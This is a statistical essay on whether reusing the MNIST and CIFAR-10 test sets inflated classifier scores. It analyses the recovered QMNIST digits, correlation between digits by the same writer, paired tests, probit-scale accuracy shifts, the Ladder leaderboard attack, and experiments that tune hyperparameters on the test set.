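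Testing the difference between the two scores is more sensitive than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. LeNet-5's intervals, 0.82 ± 0.2 and 1.08 ± 0.1, overlap slightly. But both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions, so the margin for their difference is √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 points rather than 0.3. The observed difference of 0.26 points is larger than the 0.22-point margin.

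The ten results are far from independent, because every classifier classified the same 60,000 test digits. If they were independent, and each had an even chance of going either way, all ten would show an increase only about once in a thousand tries. But suppose that 0.3% of all digits are so unclear that nearly every classifier misreads them. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 30 of these on average, but could easily contain only 20, which would lower all ten error rates by 0.1 points at the same time.

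Ten increases in the same direction are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one. The perceptron's z of 2.9 is also the largest of the ten, so it probably overstates the evidence.

### What the two sets contain

Yadav and Bottou argue that they have "much tighter control" of the data distribution than Recht and colleagues had with CIFAR-10.1, because the published MNIST digits were a subsample of a larger set. This is true of the selection rules, but the published digits were not a simple random subsample. The reconstruction's counts can be used to work out how the two sets differ.

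The MNIST training set uses 29,050 of NIST's 58,646 student digits, which leaves 29,596 for the full test set of 60,000. The other 30,404 test digits must come from Census Bureau employees. The published test set has 5,001 student digits and 4,999 Census digits, so the recovered set has 24,595 student digits and 25,405 Census digits.

| | Published 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Student digits | 5,001 (50.0%) | 24,595 (49.2%) |
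| Student writers | 250 | the same 250 |
| Census digits | 4,999 (50.0%) | 25,405 (50.8%) |
| Census writers | 48 | about 237 |

These digit counts could be off by one, because MNIST's makers removed a duplicate. The writer labels in QMNIST provide a check on the counts. The Census writers in the test set run from number 326 to 610, the highest Census number in the labels, so there are 285 of them. Adding the 250 students gives 535 writers. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) used the same labels to sort writers and also found 535 in the MNIST test data. The derived count of 30,404 Census digits averages 107 per writer, the same as for the first 500 Census writers in NIST's collection.

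The small difference in the share of digits written by students can't explain the higher error rates. Students' digits are harder, and the recovered set has slightly fewer of them, so this difference alone should have made that set very slightly easier.

The 5,001 published student digits also appear to be a random selection of digits written by the same 250 students who wrote the recovered ones, with about 20 digits per student in the published set and 98 in the recovered set. The claim of tight control is well founded for this half of the data.

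The Census half, by contrast, is still in NIST's writer-by-writer order, and the published set has the first 4,999 digits. They come from 48 people with consecutive writer numbers, whereas the recovered Census digits come from about five times as many other people. NIST collected its forms in batches, and a short run of consecutive writers may well come from a single batch. If those 48 people happened to write more clearly than the average Census employee, the published test set would be easier than the recovered one even if nobody had ever tuned on it.

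### Why digits by one writer are not independent

The formulas for confidence intervals and for z assume that each digit is an independent trial, but digits written by the same person are not independent. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, mentions that sevens with a bar through the stem, as many Europeans write them, were far more common among the students than among the Census employees. A person who writes one seven that way will probably write them all that way, so a classifier that misreads one is likely to misread the others too.

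Statisticians describe the effect with a simple formula. If each writer contributes m digits, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two digits by the same writer, the variance of the measured error rate grows by a factor of

1 + ( m − 1 ) × ρ.

With 104 digits per writer, even a correlation of 0.02 roughly triples the variance. The 4,999 Census digits would then be about as informative as 1,600 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary one.

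Grother's figures suggest that the effect is about this large. He divided the digits of the first 500 Census writers into ten blocks of 50 writers each, trained a classifier similar to nearest neighbours on nine blocks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every block. The average error was 1.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between blocks. If the roughly 5,300 digits in each block were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.18 points. For the students, the average error was 3.8% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points, compared with 0.25 if the digits were independent.

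The variance between blocks was therefore about three times what would be expected under independence for the Census employees and four times for the students. These ratios are rough because there were only ten blocks and the published figures have one decimal place. The Census digits in the published MNIST test set come from almost exactly one such block of 50 consecutive writers. For a classifier of this kind, replacing that block with another would typically change the Census error by a few tenths of a point, and the error on the whole test set by half as much. The error of nearest neighbours was 0.24 points higher on the recovered digits, and the choice of Census writers could account for much of that increase.

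In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) considered 10,000 independent characters enough to measure an error rate of around 1%, and suggested that 100 characters from each of 100 writers would provide them. The Census half of the published test set also has about 100 characters per writer, but the variation between Grother's blocks suggests that characters collected this way are not fully independent.

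These numbers allow a rough correction to the z values. The student digits need no adjustment, since both sets sample the same students and differences between students largely cancel. For the Census digits, the variance should be about three times as large. If about 31% of a classifier's errors are on Census digits, as in Grother's study, z falls from 2.6 to about 2.0 for LeNet-5 and from 2.9 to about 2.3 for the perceptron. These two differences are among the largest of the ten, and after the correction they are near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce.

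Yadav and Bottou noticed that 48 writers is a small number but considered this a minor problem, because these digits are much cleaner than the others and add little to the total error. This is a good argument, and it also limits how much the choice of writers can explain. VGG-11's error rate on the recovered digits corresponds to 53 errors in 10,000, and about 16 of those would be on Census digits if the same 31% applies. VGG-11 made 16 fewer errors on the published digits, so the 48 writers could explain the entire difference only if it had misread none of their digits. For the writers to explain LeNet-5's entire difference, it would have needed to misread about 7 of their digits instead of the expected 33.

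An easy group of Census writers could therefore have caused some of the difference for these networks, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from a lucky selection of student digits or from adaptive overfitting. Applying the 31% figure to modern networks is a guess, because their errors may be distributed differently from those of a 1993 classifier.

Wagstaff's experiments also suggest, less directly, that the writer affects error rates. Wagstaff assembled five-digit ZIP Codes from QMNIST digits, taking all the digits in each code from one writer. A support vector machine with a 2.07% error rate on single MNIST digits would misread 1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁵, or about 9.9%, of these codes if the digits were equally hard and the errors independent. It misread 7.0%. Wagstaff suggests that the mix of digits in ZIP Codes is part of the reason.

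The paper gives two more possible reasons. If errors cluster by writer, several will often fall in the same code, so fewer codes will be wrong. Wagstaff also added about 1,250 Census employees to the writers of the MNIST test digits, so only about one writer in seven was a student, and the handwriting was probably easier to read. The experiment does not show how much each reason contributes.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found a related difference between the MNIST training set and the published test set, which were built the same way but with digits from different writers. The sixes in the two sets differed far more than expected by chance if all the digits were independent (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), though they judged the difference harmless. This p-value is probably too small, because digits by the same writer are not independent. The result still fits the idea that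 two groups of writers can produce detectably different digits under the same selection rules.

### Separating writer selection from test-set reuse

The QMNIST labels would allow a direct test that compares a classifier's error on the 5,001 published student digits with its error on the 24,595 recovered ones. The same 250 people wrote both sets, so the choice of writers cannot explain a difference. A higher error on the recovered student digits would have to come from luck or adaptive overfitting. If the error rose only on the Census digits, the 48 writers would be the more likely cause.

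There are enough student digits for the comparison to be useful. If LeNet-5's entire increase in error came from them, its error on student digits would rise by about 0.5 points, which is more than the 95% margin of uncertainty of a little under 0.4 points.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Wagstaff, who worked closely with the labels, lists as open questions whether some writers are harder to read and whether some of NIST's collection methods produced easier digits. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) mentions the labels but describes the test digits as a single set of 60,000, and a score on that mixture can't show a difference between the published and recovered digits. The selection of writers is still an untested explanation for some of the increase in error, alongside adaptive overfitting.

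There is reason to suspect some adaptive overfitting. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) says that MNIST has no separate development set for choosing settings, and that this leads people to tune on the test digits. It recommends considering the number of tuned settings when judging a published error rate. Yadav and Bottou compared settings on the published test digits, so some of the MNIST errors in the table are the lowest of several. This should matter little for nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, because the same settings did best on the recovered digits.

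Yadav and Bottou use the term "testing set rot" for the damage that long use does to a test set. They conclude that it exists but is "far less severe than feared", and that a change in the data distribution is much more dangerous than overusing a suitable test set. The data support the claim about severity well. If the recovered digits are a fair sample of the original distribution, reuse can have lowered a classifier's error by at most the increase observed on those digits plus the margin of uncertainty. That limit is about 0.2 points for the ensemble, half a point for LeNet-5 and, after allowing for clustering, just under 0.8 points for the perceptron. Even a reduction of 0.8 points would leave most of the progress in the public MNIST table intact, though 0.2 points is as large as many of the reported improvements among the best methods.

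The evidence that testing set rot exists at all is weaker. A small amount of adaptive overfitting would produce small increases in all ten classifiers, but so would an easy first sample, made up of 48 writers with clear handwriting and a slightly lucky choice of student digits. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison also leaves out the models most likely to have benefited from reuse. Wagstaff gives the best accuracy on the standard test set as 99.87%, reached in 2021, or 13 misread digits out of 10,000. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* puts the human error rate at about 0.2%, or 20 digits, although nobody had measured it on the whole test set. A classifier that beats this figure may read unclear digits better than people do, or it may get the last few right because of selection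 on those 10,000 images. A score on QMNIST50K would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither the 2021 model nor any from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published one.

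## Why rankings survive when scores fall

Every classifier scored lower on CIFAR-10.1 and on the recovered MNIST digits, but their order hardly changed. A ranking can stay the same when scores fall because the order of any two classifiers depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If a test set happens to be easy, both scores rise, but the difference between them changes much less.

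### Two classifiers on the same digits

Yadav and Bottou illustrate this with two imaginary classifiers and 10,000 test digits. The first misreads 200 digits, an error rate of 2.0%, and the second misreads 170, or 1.7%. They have 160 of these errors in common, which leaves 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. The remaining 9,950 digits don't help show which classifier is better, since both get them right or both get them wrong.

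If the two were equally accurate, each of the 50 separating digits would be like the toss of a fair coin. A paired comparison asks whether a fair coin could plausibly produce a split as uneven as 40 to 10. Write m₁ for the number of digits that only the first classifier misreads and m₂ for the number that only the second misreads. In m tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √m, so the test statistic is

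z = ( m₁ − m₂ ) / √( m₁ + m₂ ) = 30 / √50 ≈ 4.2.

The first classifier counts as worse with 95% confidence if z is at least 1.64. This threshold is lower than the usual 2 because the test only checks whether the first classifier is worse, not whether it is better. A fair coin would give a z of 4.2 or more about once in 90,000 tries.

The same error rates would be much weaker evidence if each classifier had been tested on a separate set of 10,000 digits. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.19 percentage points instead of 0.07, and z would be only 1.6.

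Yadav and Bottou add that four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to call a classifier worse. This is a little optimistic, because it assumes that the better classifier misreads no digit that the other one reads correctly, and because the normal approximation is poor for such small numbers. Even under that assumption, it would take five extra errors, since four coin tosses all land heads one time in 16, which is above the 5% threshold. If 50 digits are misread by only one of the two classifiers, the difference has to be at least 12 errors.

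This accounts for the two swaps in the MNIST ranking. Both were between classifiers whose published scores differed by only four test digits, which is too small a lead to be good evidence that one network was better than the other.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who makes many comparisons will sometimes pass the significance threshold by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To be 95% sure that K conclusions are all correct, the researcher allows each a 5%/K chance of being wrong instead of 5%. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most the sum of the K separate chances, which is 5%.

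Write z(p) for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Each of K paired comparisons then has to satisfy

m₁ − m₂ ≥ z( 0.05 / K ) × √( m₁ + m₂ ),

and the interval for each of K error rates becomes

e ± z( 0.025 / K ) × √( e × (1 − e) / n ).

Yadav and Bottou calculate that the split of 40 to 10 passes this test for any K up to 4,545, though exact coin-toss probabilities give a limit of about 4,200. The error rates become uncertain after far fewer experiments. After 50, the multiplier z has risen from 2 to 3.3, and the interval for the first classifier is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%. The researcher can still be confident that the second classifier is better, but no longer knows whether the first one's error rate is closer to 1.6% or 2.4%.

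The correction grows slowly, and even for a million experiments the multiplier is only 5.5. But it assumes that the researcher fixed all K comparisons before seeing any result. In practice, researchers look at which classifier won and then decide what to build next, so K has to include every comparison they might have made if the scores had come out differently.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give an upper limit for this number in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A score on n images can take n + 1 different values. If a researcher follows a fixed rule for choosing the next classifier from the earlier scores, the classifier in round k could therefore be any of up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) possibilities. For 10,000 images and three rounds, that is already about 100 million, so the limit of 4,545 is no guarantee for a benchmark with MNIST's history. The example does support the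 more modest claim that reusing a test set makes error rates unreliable long before it makes comparisons unreliable.

### Classifiers that fail on the same images

Pairing helps most when few images separate the two classifiers. Mania and colleagues define the similarity of two classifiers as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a new image. If the classifiers had error rates e₁ and e₂ and made their mistakes independently, their similarity would be

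e₁ × e₂ + (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂).

For the two digit classifiers above, this gives 96.4%, so about 363 digits would separate them instead of 50.

Classifiers tend to get the same images right and wrong. Across 66 ImageNet classifiers, the average similarity was 0.85, compared with 0.62 if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, a program that searches automatically for good network designs, on CIFAR-10. Twenty designs picked at random from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%. If the designs made mistakes independently, the similarity would have been 93.8%. So for two such designs, one is right and the other wrong on about 250 of the 10,000 test images, rather than about 620.

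When designs make similar mistakes, picking the one with the best score inflates that score less. Suppose someone keeps the best of 100 designs that all have a true accuracy of 96.8%. If the designs' mistakes were independent, the winner's score would be about 0.44 percentage points too high. With the similarity that Mania and colleagues measured, it would be about 0.28 points too high. The inflation is smaller because a test set that is easy for one design is easy for all of them, which raises every score and gives no design an advantage. This reduces the inflation by about a third, so similarity can only partly explain why the benchmarks have held up.

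Mania and colleagues measure the benefit of similarity between classifiers by how many classifiers one test set can support. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a standard correction for multiple comparisons allows 257,397 classifiers, fixed in advance, before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity raises the limit about fourfold for ImageNet and about tenfold for the CIFAR-10 designs.

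The gain exceeds 10,000-fold under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every classifier and that mistakes on the others are independent. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers do not behave exactly like this, but they expect the difference to make the true limit even higher.

Mania and colleagues' proof for classifiers chosen in response to earlier scores is harder to apply, because it depends on the similarity of all the classifiers a researcher might have tried, and the experiments measured only the ones actually tried. Mania and colleagues also do not explain why the classifiers are so similar.

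### A mixture of easy and hard images

Pairing and similarity concern images from a single distribution, so they cannot fully explain why the ranking carried over to CIFAR-10.1, whose photographs seem to be harder. They also cannot fully explain why the old and new scores lie so close to a straight line.

In 2018, Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model in which every test set is a mixture of easy and hard images. A classifier has an error rate e on the easy images and κ times that on the hard ones, with the same κ for every classifier. If the share of hard images is p in the old test set and q in the new one, then

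old error = (1 − p) × e + p × κe = (1 − p + κp) × e,

new error = (1 − q + κq) × e.

Dividing the second by the first removes e, the only quantity that differs between classifiers:

r = new error / old error = (1 − q + κq) / (1 − p + κp).

If hard images cause five times as many errors, for example, and their share rises from 10% to 40%, then r = 2.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.86. Every classifier makes 1.86 times as many errors as before. In terms of accuracy, this is the line

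new accuracy = r × old accuracy + (1 − r).

The last line of the published derivation omits the constant 1 − r. For a classifier that scores 93% on the old images, the formula as printed gives a score of 173% on the new ones. Restoring the constant gives 87%.

The corrected model predicts a straight line that doesn't quite match the data, because it assumes the ratio of new to old errors is the same for every classifier. The observed ratio rises with accuracy, as the table shows for the five classifiers from the earlier CIFAR-10.1 table. The last column is for a second model, which fits better.

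| Classifier | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | New error / old error | New accuracy predicted by one probit shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.8 | 95.5 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 2.4 | 92.6 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0 | 84.9 | 2.2 | 84.8 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 2.0 | 77.3 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 1.9 | 73.0 |

One could repair the mixture by adding a third group of images that every classifier gets wrong. If the new set had more of these than the old one, the formula for the new error would include a constant, as the fitted line does (new error = 1.69 × old error + 3.7). But that line overestimates the error rate of AutoAugment PyramidNet, predicting 6.4% when the actual rate was 4.5%.

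### Skill and difficulty

The 2019 model from Recht and colleagues replaces the two groups with a continuous scale of difficulty. A classifier with skill s correctly labels an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), and τ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The earlier formula for its overall accuracy, Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ), holds because Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z + τ is below s, where Z is a standard normal variable. For a randomly drawn image, Z + τ is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1.

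Now let the old test set have mean difficulty μ₁ and spread σ₁, and the new one μ₂ and σ₂. Writing the formula for both sets and eliminating s gives a straight line on the probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

If the two spreads are equal, u is 1 and v is the common downward shift. VGG's 93.0% corresponds to 1.476 on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.45 gives 1.026, which corresponds to 84.8%, close to VGG's actual new score of 84.9%. The last column of the table shows the predictions for all five classifiers using the same shift of −0.45. No prediction is off by more than 0.4 points, well within the sampling error of the new scores.

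These five fit slightly better than most. Across all 34 classifiers, the downward shift implied by the published accuracies averages 0.48 and ranges from 0.40 to 0.57.

This model describes each classifier by a single number, its skill. More skill always means higher accuracy, for any μ and σ, so only chance can change the ranking. If instead one network were better with blurred photographs and another with unusual poses, a new mix of images could reverse their order. The stable ranking on CIFAR-10.1 suggests that such specialization was minor among these classifiers.

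### Why the raw slope is above 1

The model also predicts the slope of the line in ordinary percentages. Let x be the old accuracy on the probit scale, d the size of the downward shift and φ the height of the normal curve. A small gain in old accuracy then goes with a gain in new accuracy that is larger by a factor of

φ(x − d) / φ(x) = exp( d × x − d² / 2 ).

For d = 0.45, this factor is about 1.5 at an old accuracy of 85.6%, 1.9 at 95% and 2.4 at 98.4%. It exceeds 1 whenever x is greater than d / 2, or when old accuracy is above about 59%. This includes all 34 classifiers, which were above 83%. The predicted accuracies in the table rise by 22.5 points from random features to AutoAugment PyramidNet, while the old accuracies rise by 12.8 points. This gives an average slope of 1.76, compared with the fitted slope of 1.69.

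A uniformly harder test set therefore produces a raw slope above 1, so such a slope does not by itself show that later models are more robust. Recht and colleagues wrote that robustness improves with accuracy, because the best models lost the fewest percentage points. On the probit scale, however, AutoAugment PyramidNet and random features lost the same amount.

Diminishing returns on CIFAR-10.1 should therefore be judged against the slope that harder images alone should produce, not against a slope of 1. If the fitted slope had been 1.2, each percentage point gained on the old test set would still have gone with a gain of 1.2 points on the new one, on average. But that slope would be far below the prediction, and growing overfitting could be the reason. The observed slope is close to the prediction, which is better evidence against growing overfitting than the fact that it exceeds 1.

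### Straight lines under weaker assumptions

A good fit on the probit scale does not prove that difficulty is normally distributed. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive approximately linear trends from two conditions that do not involve difficulty.

One condition is that the classifiers are nearly ordered, meaning that a more accurate classifier rarely misses an image that a less accurate one gets right. Among 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers, such images made up less than 8% of the test set for every pair, and at most 4% for most pairs.

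The other condition limits how much the two test sets differ. Among three perfectly ordered classifiers, the middle one leads the weakest by the share of images that only the weakest misses, and the strongest leads the middle one by the share that only the strongest gets right. If both shares are larger in the new test set by the same factor, both leads grow by that factor, and plotting new accuracy against old puts the three classifiers on a line whose slope is that factor. If the two factors differ only moderately, the three points still lie close to a line.

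Neither condition is enough alone. In Mania and Sra's example, three ordered classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test set. If nothing limits how much the images change, the classifiers' accuracies on the new test set could be 50%, 90% and 90%.

The raw slope describes how the accuracy gap between classifiers changes from the old test set to the new one. AutoAugment PyramidNet led random features by 12.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 22.4 on CIFAR-10.1. The new set has a larger share of images that strong classifiers get right and weak ones get wrong, which helps preserve their order even as all the scores fall.

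The result gives a useful bound for ImageNet but a weak one for CIFAR-10.1. For ordered ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one can be at most 5.5 points away from the line through the other two. On CIFAR-10.1, some kinds of image became so much more common that the same formula would allow VGG to be about 10 points away from the line between random features and AutoAugment PyramidNet, but it is only about one point away. Something else about the images or the classifiers must also help keep the scores close to a line.

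Mania and Sra also found that a line with a single bend fits the ImageNet scores almost as well as a probit line (R² of 0.997 versus 0.998). The skill-and-difficulty model is therefore a convenient description of the scores, but not the only one that fits them well.

Old and new scores do not always fall along such a line. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on those from the new one. Some artificial changes to CIFAR-10 images, such as adding random noise, also weakened the relation between old and new scores.

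Miller and colleagues found that changing a network's settings or stopping its training early moved it along the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, but not away from it. Nobody selects half-trained networks for high test scores, so their position on the same line suggests that years of competition did not produce the line. Their designs may still have benefited from earlier selection, though.

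### What overfitting would look like on the probit scale

The probit scale stretches differences near 100%, so it is most sensitive to inflation in the best scores. If reuse had raised AutoAugment PyramidNet's old score by one point, from a true 97.4% to 98.4%, its measured shift would be 0.20 larger. The same inflation would add only 0.04 for random features.

A growing adaptivity gap would therefore appear as a shift that increases with accuracy. Suppose the new images account for a shift of 0.45, and test set reuse inflated the CIFAR-10 accuracy of AutoAugment PyramidNet by one point but did not inflate the accuracy of random features. AutoAugment PyramidNet would then have scored about 93.2% on CIFAR-10.1 instead of 95.5%, and its shift would have been 0.65.

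The published scores show little sign of this. The twenty classifiers with old accuracies of 95% or more shifted by 0.49 on average, and the other fourteen by 0.46. At an accuracy of 97%, that difference is about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 2,021 new images.

A constant gap would look different depending on whether it was constant in percentage points or on the probit scale. If reuse had inflated every old score by one percentage point, the gap would not show in the raw plot, but the probit shift would still be larger for the best classifiers (0.20 versus 0.04, as above). A gap that was constant on the probit scale would be completely hidden, because it would only add to v. But a hidden gap of 0.05 would mean an inflation of 1.1 points for random features and only 0.2 points for AutoAugment PyramidNet. It would be odd if test-set reuse had helped one of the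 oldest and least tuned methods the most.

All this assumes that the new images have the same spread of difficulty as the old ones. If the new images varied more in difficulty, u would be below 1 and the shift would grow with accuracy even without overfitting. If they varied less, u would be above 1, which could hide a growing gap. Scores on the two test sets are not enough to tell these effects apart.

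### MNIST and CIFAR-10 on one scale

The probit scale also allows a fairer comparison between the two benchmarks. The MNIST classifiers lost far fewer percentage points than the CIFAR-10 classifiers, but when accuracy is near 100%, even a considerable increase in difficulty lowers it by only a few points.

LeNet-5's accuracy fell from 99.18% to 98.92%, a shift of 0.10 on the probit scale. Across all ten classifiers, the shifts calculated from Yadav and Bottou's reported error rates range from about 0.035 for nearest neighbours to 0.12 for VGG-11. The average is 0.08, about a sixth of the average shift on CIFAR-10.1.

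The benchmarks do differ, but much less than the percentages suggest. The 15-layer VGG network lost about 30 times as many percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 as LeNet-5 did on the recovered digits, but its probit shift was only about four times as large. If the recovered digits had caused the average CIFAR-10.1 shift of 0.48, LeNet-5's error rate would have risen from 0.82% to about 2.7% instead of 1.08%. A shift of 0.08 on CIFAR-10.1 would have reduced VGG's accuracy from 93.0% to 91.9% instead of 84.9%.

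The smaller shift on MNIST is to be expected if most of the drop on CIFAR-10.1 came from selecting the photographs again, because MNIST's makers had already selected the recovered digits in 1994. The ratio of the shifts is only a rough comparison, though, because the probit scale measures difficulty relative to how much it varies within each benchmark, and the legibility of a digit and the clarity of a photograph have no common unit.

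The MNIST shifts are too uncertain to show whether newer classifiers lost more. If VGG-11 had misread ten more or ten fewer of the published 10,000 digits, its shift would have changed by nearly 0.1. The results for all ten classifiers are compatible with a common shift of 0.08. LeNet-5, from the 1990s, shifted slightly more than ResNet-18.

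## Experiments that tune on the test set deliberately

Fresh test sets show the effects of reuse only after the fact, combined with the effects of every other difference between the old and new images. Researchers can measure reuse more directly by deliberately tuning on a test set and comparing the resulting score with scores on other examples from the same distribution. Theory shows how much this tuning could inflate scores, and recent experiments show how much it does under more ordinary conditions.

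### The worst case

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the images. Suppose a test set has n examples, each with one of two possible labels, and its owner keeps the labels secret but reports the accuracy of any list of guesses. An attacker submits k lists of random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and labels each example by a majority vote of the remaining lists.

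Blum and Hardt prove that the accuracy of this final list is likely to exceed 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n). Accuracy on new examples would still be 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about what determines the labels.

With n = 10,000, the score of a random list varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lists that score 50% or more average about 50.4%, so each of their guesses is right with a probability of about 0.504. A vote adds up these tiny advantages. If m lists remain, the number of correct votes on an example averages 0.504 × m, with a standard deviation of about √m / 2. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about

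Φ( 0.004 × m / ( √m / 2 ) ) = Φ( 0.008 × √m ).

About half of the lists remain, so 1,000 submissions leave 500 voters and give an apparent accuracy of 57%.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list (%) | Majority vote (%) | Either one on new examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 51.9 | 71.4 | 50 |

Someone who only picks the best single list gains much less. Arora and Zhang (2021) explain in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the error grows like √(log k / n) if all k classifiers are fixed before anyone sees a score, but can grow like √(k/n) if later classifiers depend on earlier scores. In the second case, a test set could become essentially useless once k exceeds n, the number of examples. Blum and Hardt's attacker uses the feedback only once, to build the final vote.

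Ordinary researchers train classifiers on separate training images instead of guessing labels as this attacker does. Their classifiers make similar mistakes, so each new score reveals little about the test labels that earlier scores had not. Researchers also tend to keep only the best version, while the attacker extracts a little information from each of hundreds of mediocre lists.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites theoretical results showing that overfitting through test-set reuse is harder when there are many classes. Knowing that a guess is wrong reveals the right label when there are only two classes, but leaves nine possibilities with the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

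### Choosing settings on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured what happens when a researcher misuses the test set only to choose hyperparameters. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, 7,200 of them on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they pooled the official training and test images and drew a new split for every run. Each split had 60,000 training images, drawn from the pool with replacement, so some images appeared several times and about 37% of the pool was left out. They divided these unused images at random into validation and test sets of about 11,000 each.

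The researchers carried out 30 runs for each of eight network designs. In each run, they trained the design with 30 randomly chosen combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum (how far each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones), number of training steps and random seed. They then picked the trained network with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy. The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between these two networks' test accuracies. Both come from the same 30 networks, so only the selection rule can cause a difference.

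| Network | Winner chosen on validation set: test accuracy (%) | Winner chosen on test set: test accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | 95.36 | 95.47 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | 94.68 | 94.79 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.43 | 94.51 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.74 | 93.81 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.61 | 93.73 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
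| VGG, 15 layers | 93.58 | 93.71 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-32 | 93.10 | 93.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-20 | 92.34 | 92.52 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The gain averaged 0.12 percentage points, or about 13 of the 11,000 test images. That is roughly half the standard deviation between runs, so drawing a different split and retraining would typically change a network's score by more than tuning on the test set did. In 116 of the 240 runs (48.3%), there was no gain, almost always because the same configuration scored best on both sets. If one configuration is clearly better than the rest, chance differences between the sets are unlikely to change which one scores best. Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier hyperparameter searches, about 60% of which showed no overfitting from the search.

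Fregonara and colleagues report that the gain is statistically significant for every design, but this is a weak result because the winner on the test set can never have a lower test accuracy than the winner on the validation set. The size of the gain is more informative, and it is a fair estimate of the inflation. The validation and test sets are interchangeable, so on average the two winners should be equally accurate on new images, and only the test-set winner has an inflated test score.

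The researchers checked this on CIFAR-10.1 and found that the advantage had disappeared, with the two kinds of winning configuration averaging 86.16% and 86.12%. When they chose configurations directly on CIFAR-10.1, accuracy there rose by about 0.4 points, more than three times the gain on the larger test set. A larger gain is expected on such a small test set, especially because the networks make more mistakes on it.

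The other benchmarks also show the effect of test-set size. MNIST-1D, a simplified relative of MNIST whose examples are short one-dimensional signals, has only about 736 test examples. Gains on it ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 points. On three language tasks with 500 to 1,800 test examples, gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points.

The ranking of the eight designs on CIFAR-10 was the same under both selection rules, and so was the ranking on MNIST-1D. Across the three language tasks, only two pairs of neighbouring models changed places, and both differences in accuracy were well below the variation between runs. But the ranking is reliable only if researchers use the same rule for every model. ResNet-44 beats VGG by a few hundredths of a point when both are tuned on validation images or both on test images, but VGG wins by 0.1 points if it alone is tuned on the test set.

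These gains are tiny compared with the drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1. The 15-layer VGG design appears in both studies, and its 8.1-point drop is about 60 times its 0.13-point gain. One round of hyperparameter tuning on the test set therefore cannot explain the drop.

Thirty trials are far fewer than a whole community runs over years of tuning. A longer search of the same kind would probably not change the result much, since the luckiest of a million equally good versions is expected to be only about 2.4 times as far above average as the luckiest of 30. But random search ignores earlier results, which researchers use to decide what to try next. The experiment also started from designs that the community had already selected, partly by their scores on the official test images. Any advantage from that selection would raise the validation and test scores equally, because the pool mixes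 the official test images into both sets. The cross-validation on the original CIFAR-10 images is better evidence about that earlier selection.

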